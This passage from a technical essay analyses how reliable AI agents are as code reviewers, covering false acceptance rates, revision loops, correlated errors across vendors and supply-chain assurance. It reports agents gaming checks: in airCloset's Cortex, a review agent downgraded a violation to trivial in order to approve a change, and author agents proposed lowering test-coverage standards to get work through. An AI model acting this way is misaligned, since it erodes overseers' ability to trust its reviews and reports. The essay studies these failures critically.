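The main doubt about these figures is that a stricter test derived from one particular fix may check for behaviour that the problem report did not require. When Shen and colleagues had Opus classify the 55 wrong changes, it judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour in 32 cases, clearly required it in only 6, and was unclear in 14. In the remaining 3, no test failed, and the researchers had found the defect by reading the code.

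Approving some of those 32 changes may therefore have been right, which could also explain why reviewers so often described a defect but approved the change anyway. Excluding those 32, Opus at high effort approved 8 of 23 wrong changes, or 35%. It approved only one of the six whose defect clearly violated the report, but six cases are too few for a reliable rate. The classification is also uncertain, because Opus was judging the tests that it had failed to satisfy as a reviewer.

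Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review changes before they go further, and Zhang is a member of that project. A finding that no setting is a strong safeguard does not obviously benefit them.

### How many approved changes would be wrong?

The share of approved changes that are defective depends on both the false acceptance rate and how many of the incoming changes are wrong. The researchers picked a sample in which most changes were wrong, but among all the agents' published Django changes that pass the ordinary tests, the stricter tests reject 1,162 of 6,973, or 16.7%.

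Let *w* be the share of incoming changes that are wrong, *f* the false acceptance rate and *a* the share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved changes that are wrong is then:

*wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose 1,000 changes arrive, 167 wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort approves 45% of the wrong ones, about 76, and 94% of the correct ones, about 785. So 76 of the 861 approved changes are wrong, or 8.8%. Without a reviewer, 16.7% would be wrong, so the review roughly halves the error rate. Opus also rejects about 139 changes, a third of which are correct.

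The share of approved changes that are wrong depends heavily on the quality of the incoming work. If half the incoming changes were wrong, about a third of those that Opus approved at high effort would be wrong.

The doubt about the tests lowers both the number of wrong changes in this calculation and the number wrongly approved. Of the 60 sampled changes that failed the stricter tests, only 20 failed a test that the report required or might have required. If the same proportion held for all the Django changes that failed those tests, about 56 in 1,000 Django changes would be wrong. Opus at high effort approved 8 of the 20, which corresponds to about 22 of the 56. The share of its approvals that are wrong would then fall from 8.8% to a little under 3%, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample.

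### What happens when a rejected change comes back?

So far, a rejection has been final. In practice, the author agent revises the change and submits it again. Let *r* be the probability that a rejection leads to a repair of the defect. In each round of review, a defective change can go one of three ways:

1. The reviewer approves it, with probability *f*, and it merges with the defect.
2. The reviewer rejects it and the author agent repairs the defect, with probability (1 − *f*)*r*. The repaired change then passes.
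3. The reviewer rejects it but the revision leaves the defect in place, with probability (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*). Another round begins.

In the earlier product cache example, the reviewer might object that the unit of the number 60 is unclear. The author agent could respond by renaming the variable without changing the number, and the reviewer could still approve the mistake in the next review.

If every round is independent of the ones before, the chance of merging with the defect in the first round is *f*. In the second it is *f* times the probability of getting there, which is (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*), and so on. The sum over all rounds is:

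*f* / (1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*))

For *f* = 0.45 and *r* = 0.5, the first round contributes 45%, the second about 12% and the third about 3%. The total over all rounds is 62%. It falls to 51% if four in five rejections lead to a repair, and rises to 80% if only one in five does.

The result never falls below *f*, because the denominator can't exceed 1. Even if the author agent repaired every defect the reviewer rejected, the 45% that the reviewer approved the first time would remain.

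The review loop ends only when an agent approves the defective change or repairs the defect. The chance that the defect is approved therefore depends on how likely approval is relative to repair in each round. Rounds in which neither happens make the loop longer but don't change that chance.

The loop still helps. With no review, all 167 wrong changes in the earlier example would merge. The loop would repair about 63 of them and merge about 104. A reviewer whose rejections were final would let through only 76, but it would also discard all the work it rejected, including some correct changes.

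Limiting the number of review rounds can help if the author agent often fails to repair defects. For instance, if only one rejection in ten leads to a repair, the agents merge 89% of defective changes when rounds are unlimited and 67% when a person takes over after two rejections. If half the rejections lead to a repair, the same limit lowers the figure only from 62% to 57%, because most of the approvals come before the limit applies.

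### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but a reviewer may give the same verdict every time. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the changes again at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true reversal rate could be as high as 16%, but even at that rate the reviews would be far from independent.

If verdicts on a given defect never changed, a rejected change would keep failing until someone repaired or abandoned it. With *f* = 0.45, the share that merged with the defect would then be 45%, whatever the value of *r*. If verdicts repeated only some of the time, the share would be between 45% and 62% for *r* = 0.5.

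However, these repeats were new reviews of identical code. In a revision loop, the code changes between rounds, and the reviewer may also see the author's reply and its own earlier comments. Any of these could change the verdict, even if the defect is still there.

Later rounds of review could also be worse than the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and compared ways of reviewing them. A second review in the session that had produced and already reviewed the work found 22.7% of the errors on average, while a review in a new session with the same model found 27.1%. The second review also scored significantly worse on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. This is only weak evidence that *f* would rise in later rounds, because Song could not check the records of these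 sessions against the model's original output, and the reviewers listed errors without approving or rejecting anything.

Repairs can also introduce new defects, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the programs a review fixes separately from those it breaks. If a fifth of repairs replaced one defect with another, an *r* of 0.5 would effectively be 0.4, and the share of defective merges would rise from 62% to 67%.

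False alarms expose correct changes to the same risk. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models can be systematically too strict when they judge whether code meets its requirements. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a change, the author agent has to alter code that already works. The formula omits this case because it starts with a defective change.

### A loop with eleven rounds

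In *Human-on-the-Loop*, airCloset's chief technology officer, Tsuji, describes Cortex, an AI platform that the company built for its own use. Cortex runs a revision loop with almost no human review. When someone opens a pull request, a script on the assigned reviewer's computer starts Claude Code. The agent checks the change under nine headings, such as security, tests and documentation, and approves it or requests changes. If it requests changes, a script on the author's computer starts a separate Claude Code session, which revises the code and pushes it for another review. By default, the system merges the change once the review agent has approved it and all automated checks have passed.

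In the 30 days to 21 May 2026, Cortex merged 769 pull requests this way. The median time to merge was 31 minutes. Pull requests averaged 10.8 rounds of review, and one needed 56.

If each of these pull requests received one approval, at the end, about one review in eleven was an approval. That seems far stricter than Opus in the Django experiment, though much of the strictness concerns the company's own conventions. In Tsuji's example, the first review raised three critical and two minor points, all about labels in the code, documentation or tests rather than errors in what the program did.

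Whether a defect gets merged depends on whether approval or repair comes first. Suppose a reviewer approves a defective change in only 9% of rounds, but just one in twenty of its rejections leads to a repair of the defect, because the rest are about something else. The change then has a 66% chance of merging with the defect, slightly higher than with the reviewer that approved 45%. If half the rejections led to a repair, the chance would be 17%. The number of rounds alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because each extra round is another chance to approve the defect as well as to notice it.

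Tsuji doesn't say how many defects reached users, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. The 769 include repairs that agents made after alarms from the running system. Problems must therefore have followed some changes, but he doesn't say how many of those problems came from changes an agent had approved.

He acknowledges two ways the loop went wrong. In the first, the review agent found a violation, noted that existing code had the same fault, downgraded the violation to trivial and approved the change. airCloset then changed the review instructions to ban this excuse and several similar ones.

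In the second, the author agent sometimes proposed to relax the standard instead of correcting a violation, for example by lowering the share of code that tests had to cover. The formula does not account for this, since the change would pass without a repair and without the reviewer missing anything. airCloset now requires a person to approve any change that relaxes a standard.

Before Cortex assigned a severity to every checklist item, the same violation could count as major in one pull request and trivial in another, depending on the session. So verdicts there seem to have been less repeatable than the 20 repeated Opus reviews suggest, at least where the instructions were vague.

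### OpenAI's agent-to-agent reviews

A team at OpenAI had already built a product in a similar way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex wrote every line of the code, including the tests. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests and accumulated roughly a million lines of code. The team started with three engineers and later grew to seven.

Codex first reviews its own change, then requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats this until all of them are satisfied. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own changes.

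Requiring approval from several reviewers should lower *f*, because a defect then has to get past all of them in the same round. It helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. The rule also means the loop stops only when everyone approves, so any disagreement leads to another attempt.

OpenAI's team lets few conditions block a merge, and it often handles unreliable tests by rerunning them later. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and acknowledges that the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced fewer changes. It may be reasonable for an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and a few outside testers. It would be harder to defend for payment software, where correcting the code doesn't undo the damage.

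He reports no defect rate either, but he says that Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results until they handed most of this work to other agents. Bad code that passes review can therefore become the model for later changes, which may then look normal to a reviewer that compares new code with old.

### When the reviewer can see an earlier verdict

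In all the cases so far, the reviewer relies on its own judgement, but it could also approve a defective change by following someone else's. A GitHub pull request shows its earlier reviews, so an agent that reads the whole discussion may see that another agent has approved the change.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier preprint by Song, reports a small experiment on this. One agent reviewed three pieces of work and produced 15 findings. A second agent saw the findings and the reasons for them, and had to confirm or reject each one. It confirmed all 15. A third agent then reviewed the confirmed findings and accepted them all.

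The result is notable because the findings had an F1 score of only 0.33. Each piece of work contained five planted errors, so this score means that only about a third of the findings matched one. Some of the others may have been real flaws that nobody had planted.

The experiment has serious limits. It used three pieces of work and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had no comparison group in which the later agents worked without seeing the first agent's reasoning. In his later paper, Song says that nobody has peer-reviewed his earlier preprints and declines to rely on their conclusions. The agents agreed with claims that something was wrong, and they may be less ready to accept a claim that a change is fine.

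A much larger study finds a weaker effect, at least for code-related material. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts many times each on a scale from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt mentioned an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades on average. For the five texts that answered code-review tasks, however, the average drop was only about 0.05 points, which is statistically consistent with no effect.

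All the earlier scores in this test were low, so it shows that an earlier rejection can make a later grade harsher, but not that an earlier approval makes a reviewer more lenient. In a revision loop, harsher grading would work against approving defects. In a second test, on a company's classification data, the researchers attached wrong labels to items that the model had originally classified correctly, and the model switched to the wrong label in about 10% of cases. This suggests that an earlier verdict can lead to new errors, although the task did not involve approving code.

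Two other studies suggest the same. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that prompt cues about authority or earlier refinement changed how the two small models it tested judged code. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of earlier, different cases influenced new approval decisions, and that the facts of those cases had the opposite influence. This finding could matter for a review agent that looks up past pull requests as precedents.

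Together, these studies make it plausible that a reviewer would defer to an earlier approval, but none measures this for a code change that is about to merge. The obvious precaution is to withhold earlier verdicts until the reviewer has reached its own. This is easy to do, but there is little evidence that it helps. In Song's later experiment, a new session that saw only the finished work did slightly better than the session that had produced it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

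### When each agent leaves the check to the other

Two agents can also miss a defect without either copying the other's verdict, when each relies on a check that the other doesn't carry out. An author agent may submit work without careful testing because a reviewer will examine it, and the review agent may then approve the work because the author has supposedly tested it.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Song tested whether reviewers accept more defective changes when told that another agent will check the change after them. A test could give this message to only some reviewers and compare the two groups' false acceptance rates. Shen and colleagues plan further studies of notes from the change's author and of votes among several reviewers, which would come close to such a test.

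The existing data do include approvals with the same practical effect. In 111 reviews, the reviewer described the defect in a comment but still approved the change. A person or an author agent might still act on the comment, but with auto-merge, the change may merge before anyone does.

A case involving two vendors' products shows how the people who set up a system can build such a gap into it. Bob (2026), in *Autonomous PR Management*, is a post in the name of an AI agent that maintains its own repository together with a programmer named Erik. Bob writes the changes, and Greptile, a review agent from another company, reviews them. A script then merges a pull request without human involvement if four conditions hold:

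- It belongs to Bob's own repository.
- All the files it changes fall into permitted categories, such as tests, internal tools or ordinary documentation.
- The automated checks have passed.
- Greptile has reviewed it and left no unresolved comments.

In the first pull request to complete this process, Greptile found two minor issues. Bob fixed them and requested another review, which found none. The script merged the change about 45 minutes after Bob first submitted it.

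The fourth condition treats the absence of open comments as approval. At first, the script counted every unresolved comment, so old comments kept blocking changes that Bob had already corrected. It now ignores comments from before the latest review, which solved that problem. But if Bob fails to correct a defect and Greptile doesn't mention it again, the original comment no longer blocks the merge. This is the third outcome in the formula, followed by an approval.

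Bob reports no harm from this arrangement. The permitted categories limit the damage a mistake could do, and changes to security settings, automated checks or the agent's own main instructions still go to Erik. Bob doesn't say in the post which models it and Greptile run on, so the two may be more alike than their names suggest. The post is also an agent's account of its own work, with no independent count of the defects that got through.

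### When two agents approve each other's work in turn

GitHub doesn't let agents approve their own pull requests, but two agents can still approve each other's. Copilot and Codex review many of each other's changes, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's counts don't show whether either agent approved any of those changes or whether one review influenced another.

Cortex comes closer, because its review agents approve changes. Each developer's computer can review one pull request and author another, so two computers can approve each other's changes on the same day. Both run the same script and product. Tsuji does not report how often this happens or whether such pairs let more defects through.

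An agent that starts each review in a new session doesn't remember earlier approvals, so it can't return one as a favor, and reciprocal approval is not a problem in itself. The danger is greater when the two changes depend on each other. For example, one pull request might switch the product cache's expiry times from seconds to milliseconds, while another adds code that stores records for 60 units, meant as seconds. If each reviewer looks at one change and assumes that the other fits it, both can approve, and the mistake exists only once both changes have merged.

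## Does a reviewer from another vendor give an independent check?

If an author agent misreads a requirement, a reviewer running the same model may well misread it the same way. The obvious remedy is to have another company's model do the review. GitHub did this in April 2026 with Rubber Duck, an experimental feature of Copilot's command-line tool. When a Claude model writes the code, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 critiques its plan, code and tests, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026). In one trial, GPT-5.4 flagged a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which would have dropped three of four search categories without an error message.

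GitHub says that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck, a reviewer that runs on GPT-5.4, closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. But a second Sonnet session might have closed part of the gap too, and GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Sonnet. Using a different vendor explains the improvement only if the two models tend to miss different defects.

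### The chance that both reviewers miss a defect

Suppose a change needs approval from two review agents, and either can stop it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their false acceptance rates. A defective change gets through only if both approve it, which happens with probability:

*P*(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *C*

Here *C* is the covariance of their misses. It is zero if the reviewers miss defects independently and positive if they tend to miss the same ones, which is what *correlated errors* means. With *ρ* for the correlation, which is 1 when two equally good reviewers miss exactly the same defects, the covariance is:

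*C* = *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two reviewers each approve 45% of defective changes, as Opus did at high effort in the Django experiment, the formula becomes 0.2025 + 0.2475*ρ*.

| Correlation | Defective changes that both approve | Chance that the second approves a defect the first has approved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 45% | 100% |

If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the second reviewer still catches about a quarter of the defects that the first missed. That may be worth a few cents per change. But a team that multiplied the two miss rates and expected 20% of defects to get past both reviewers would see 60% more defects than it planned for.

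A second reviewer also raises the number of false alarms. If two reviewers each rejected about 6% of correct changes, which is Opus's rate, and their false alarms were independent, together they would reject about 11% of correct changes.

The formula applies only if one reviewer's objection is enough. Some products combine reviewers by voting, and then diversity can do harm. If a product reports a defect only when both reviewers find it, the chance of missing it is *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *P*(both miss). For two independent reviewers that each miss 45% of defects, that chance is 70%. Requiring agreement filters out false alarms, but it also discards real bugs that only one vendor's model found.

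### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. The students had worked apart,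 so copying probably doesn't explain the shared failures.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theoretical explanation the year before, which was that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose half of all defects are easy and a reviewer misses them 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and it misses them 80% of the time. Its average miss rate is 45%. Two such reviewers, working without contact, both miss an easy defect 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a hard one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). On average, both miss 32.5% of defects, nearly the figure in the table for a correlation of 0.5. In general, the rate at which both miss a defect exceeds the rate expected under independence by the variance of the miss rate across defects, here 0.35² or about 0.12.

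Separate sessions, separate companies and secrecy between reviewers don't make their errors independent. A second vendor helps to the extent that different defects are hard for its model. If every defect was hard for one reviewer and easy for the other, both would miss only 8% of defects (0.8 × 0.1), well below the 20% for independent reviewers. If the same defects are hard for both, the second vendor adds no more than running the first reviewer again.

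### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Different models often give the same wrong answers to exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

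When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. The effect of sharing a developer varied by dataset. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 5.5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 points and the same increase in accuracy by 1.4. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

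A smaller check with newer models points the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Because models favour some answer letters over others, Ding estimated chance agreement from how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | *p* |
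|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

These were mostly confident errors, which the models repeated when asked the same question many times. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. The answer key may be wrong for some of those six, in which case the models share a correct answer rather than an error.

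The 60% should not go into the formula as a correlation, because the formula uses how often both models are wrong, while Kim and colleagues measured how often they agree when both are wrong. Two models could each fail on 10% of the questions, both fail on only the 1% expected by chance, and choose the same tempting wrong option every time both fail. Their agreement would then be 100%, even though their misses were independent. A review agent can also miss a defect by overlooking it, without sharing another model's wrong idea. And it can run the code or look up a library's documentation, which may correct an assumption that would go uncorrected on an exam question.

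The results apply better to an author and its reviewer. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company, but it also appeared with models from other companies. Similarly, in the product cache example, a reviewer that assumes caches measure time in seconds will accept the number 60, and a model from another company may make the same assumption.

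### The experiment with 150 planted errors

Song tested directly whether a second model finds other errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions it then planted five errors in each, one of every type:

- a false fact
- an internal contradiction
- a failure to allow for the conditions of use
- a gap that would make recovery from a problem difficult
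- a missing function

Song compared ten review methods, running each three times on every piece of work, for 900 sessions in all. In four of the methods, Claude reviewed its own work. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these three models reviewed the work both with and without the request that produced it. A program then compared the findings with the list of planted errors.

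No outside model working alone did significantly better than Claude in a new session. The difference appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted an error as found if either review reported it. The reviewers in this comparison saw only the finished piece.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---:|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces without a failed session | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
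| GPT-5.4 twice, on the same 29 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than two Claude reviews, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests). Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points, and the interval, from −2.1 to 10.3, includes zero. So a team using two Claude reviews would have gained by replacing one with GPT-5.4, but it might have gained nearly as much by replacing both.

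The joint-miss formula can be applied to these counts. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Their miss rates were 63% and 57%. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 errors (36%), but both missed 65 (43%). The covariance is 0.074 and the correlation is about 0.3, so the models' misses overlapped more than independence would predict, but not completely.

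Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 errors to 87. A reviewer whose findings differ from the first's may still add little if it finds few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's findings overlapped least with Claude's, but without the request it found only about 24% of the errors. Even if its misses had been independent of Claude's, the two together would have missed about 48%, more than Claude and GPT-5.4 missed with their correlated errors.

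The code modules are the third of the data most relevant to code review, and they favour a second vendor least. On F1, which also penalises false alarms, Claude scored 40.7% on these modules, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, every outside model beat every Claude method. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten modules is a small sample. But the 56.7% figure comes mostly from prose, so a company reviewing code shouldn't expect the same gain.

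Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. By a keyword count, about 9% of these reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those cases the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in the text did not exist.

### Problems with the data

Song audited his records before publishing this version and found no raw output for the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work. Another Claude session had transcribed those sessions into files, and in several runs all 30 files carry the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions also appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 outside reviews that had crashed or returned unusable output, and he calls the remaining Claude records unverified. The excluded run was not part of the comparison in the table, but the Claude half of that comparison also uses unverified records.

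Some of the flaws may have favoured the mixed pair. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed correct findings. GPT-5.4 worked through an agent that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the list of errors, but Song can't rule out that it had access to it.

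No person checked the matches between findings and planted flaws. A finding on the right line got credit even if it described a different problem, and a real flaw that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

The size of the result also depended heavily on chance. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The published comparison uses the highest figure from each range. Even the lowest mixed pair found more errors than the highest Claude pair, which is the best argument that the gain over two Claude reviews is real. However, many of the combinations share the same few runs.

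Song repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, using models from early 2024. The mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points, a result consistent with no real advantage.

Song's design is also limited because Claude planted the errors on purpose, which better records would not change. An author agent's real mistakes are the ones it failed to notice while writing, so a reviewer running the same model is more likely to miss them too. If that effect is strong, the design understates what an outside reviewer adds, but it can't be used to measure the effect.

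### GitHub's benchmark

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is a benchmark for AI code reviewers that uses 219 real pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages (Help Net Security, *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*). GitHub gave extra weight to larger changes because tiny, single-file ones would otherwise dominate. It compiled a list of known issues from human reviews, later corrections, analysis tools and AI models, and merged the duplicates. A review agent's main score is the share of these issues it finds.

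GitHub used the benchmark to test OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3%. The equal budgets make this a fairer comparison than most. Using both models modestly reduced the share of critical bugs missed, from 38.7% to 33.8%, or by about an eighth.

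The article doesn't give a margin of error or the number of critical bugs. If there were 200, the difference would be about ten bugs. GitHub also sells the product it tuned with this benchmark.

The list of known issues leaves out bugs that all the models, the human reviewers, the analysis tools and the people who later worked on the code overlooked. Correlated errors matter most for these bugs, yet they aren't counted as missed. The true miss rates are therefore probably higher than 33.8% and 38.7%, and so is the part of the misses that all models share.

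Running several reviews can help even if they all come from one vendor. In a production test of Lite, the cheapest tier of Copilot's reviews, GitHub replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs that it merged into one review. By GitHub's measure, the share of issues found rose by 13.6% relative to the single reviewer, while the cost fell by 8%.

How much a product gains from using different models depends on how it combines their findings. Lite uses four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them report the same issue, so it can omit a bug that only one reviewer spots. Max, the most thorough tier, uses eight reviewers across three models and has another reviewer check and combine their findings. Max can therefore report a bug that only one model noticed, but the additional reviewer can also discard that bug by mistake.

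GitHub estimates that Max caught 67% of the issues in its tests, at a median cost of $7.90 per review, and that Lite caught 57%, at $0.19. The tiers differ in the number of reviewers as well as the models, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the mix of vendors.

### A result that its author withdrew

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how easily a comparison of this kind can mislead. Kwon's review system uses OpenAI's Codex to look for logic errors and Google's Gemini to look for security problems. Kwon tested each version of the system on eight files, each with a planted defect, running it three times per file for a total of 24 attempts.

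With one round of review, the system found the defect in 14 of 24 attempts. When each model then saw the other's findings and revised its own list, the system found it in 18. When the models took a second look without seeing each other's findings, the system found it in 22. A competing tool found it in 9, although it produced no output in 7 attempts.

An ordinary significance test overstates the evidence for two of these differences, 22 against 14 (*p* = 0.017) and 18 against 9 (*p* = 0.019), because it treats the 24 attempts as independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system, the three attempts all succeeded or all failed. The second and third attempts on a file therefore added very little information, and the effective sample size was closer to eight than to 24.

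Kwon therefore counted by file. The second look did better than the single round on five of the eight files, and the other three showed no difference. If the two versions were equally good, the probability that the same one would do better on all five differing files is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other *p* value rose to 0.109. Kwon withdrew both claims and estimated that a proper test would need 12 to 25 files.

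Chance variation in the first round was an even larger problem. Two versions with identical stored prompts found 15 and 20 defects before any second look. The second look then added three and two more, respectively, all in a single file. So most of the apparent gain from 14 to 22 defects arose before the feature under test ran.

Kwon had also expected that showing each model the other's findings would help, but hiding them worked at least as well, so Kwon dropped that claim too. The experiment is too small to show that sharing makes no difference, but it gives no reason to let one vendor's reviewer read the other's opinion first.

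Song's main comparison avoids the counting error because it treats each of the 30 pieces as one observation. But it is as vulnerable as Kwon's to variation between runs.

### When a second vendor only repeats the first

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues against relying on a second reviewer at all, because the models that write and review code have learned from similar material and have only the code to go by. If the code states a wrong rule clearly and consistently, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. Zietsman concludes that two correlated reviewers miss nearly as much as one. By the formula, that follows only if the correlation is close to 1, and in Song's data it is about 0.3.

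Zietsman's own experiments suggest that whether a reviewer from another vendor gives an independent check depends on the defect. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in all 25 reviews. It did worse when the code broke an industry convention. An interest-rate function used a method that bond markets don't use, and Claude approved the method in all five reviews while flagging something else.

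The third experiment gave five bugs of this second kind to four products, five times each:

| What the code got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
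| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A company that used Claude would have caught one more bug by adding Gemini but no more by adding Codex, even though OpenAI is as separate from Anthropic as Google is. Claude missed the fuel error, in which the code swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, and all five of its reviews presented the swapped values as the official rule.

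None of the four models found the error in the diagnosis codes. Adding vendors does not help when none of their models has learned the relevant rule, which is usually the case with a company's unpublished rules. A written specification would have given any of the four the rule.

Twenty failures on one rule are still evidence about only one rule, for the reason Kwon gives. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test his hypothesis, so the table shows what can happen but not how often.

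The last column covers Amazon's Q, which runs a model from Anthropic's Claude family. Q found nothing that Claude had missed, so a review agent's brand is a poor guide to its independence. Copilot's Max tier also includes a Claude model, so if Max reviews a change that Claude wrote, a model from the author's own family contributes to the verdict. Vendors can also replace the models behind their products, and two reviewers that used to run different models may end up running the same one.

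A second vendor is most likely to help when its model is at least as capable as the first, reaches its verdict before seeing the other's, and can block the change on its own. It should help most with mistakes that come from one model's particular gaps, like the fuel rule, and least when the requirement is ambiguous, the relevant rule is private, or the defect is hard for any reviewer to find.

A company can measure on its own code how much it gains from adding another vendor's reviewer. It can take defects it has already fixed, preferably ones too recent to be in the models' training data, and have each reviewer separately judge the changes that introduced them. It can then compare the number of defects that both reviewers approve with the number that pass two reviews by the better reviewer at the same cost. Fifty defects reviewed once each would be more informative than five reviewed ten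 times each.

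## What does an agent's approval prove to those who rely on the software?

Suppose the team behind the product catalogue publishes its cache code as a *package*, software that other programmers can build into their own. A company uses the package in its framework for online shops, and thousands of shops install the framework. Most of the shops' programmers have never heard of the cache package, but their websites run it. This chain of programs that depend on other people's programs is called a *software supply chain*. If the next version of the package contains a serious mistake, every shop that updates will receive it.

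The shops cannot watch anyone review the package. If the project is open source, they could read its pull requests, but many organisations use thousands of packages, according to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, and each package may depend on others. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It lets software producers make checkable claims about how they work.

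Most users cannot watch the review, so they have to rely on claims such as "every change is reviewed and approved." That claim used to imply that a second person had agreed to each change. It no longer does if the approval can come from Copilot or Claude.

Even a sound approval covers only the commits, while the shops install a package that someone has built from the code. If the builder used a different copy of the code, the approval gives the shops no assurance about the package. SLSA therefore has separate requirements for the source code and the build, and users need assurance about both.

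### Two trusted people

SLSA added its source requirements in version 1.2. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

1. The team keeps its code in a version control system.
2. The history of each protected branch is complete, and the hosting platform records who made each change and when.
3. The platform continuously enforces the rules that the organisation has chosen for those branches.
4. Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch.

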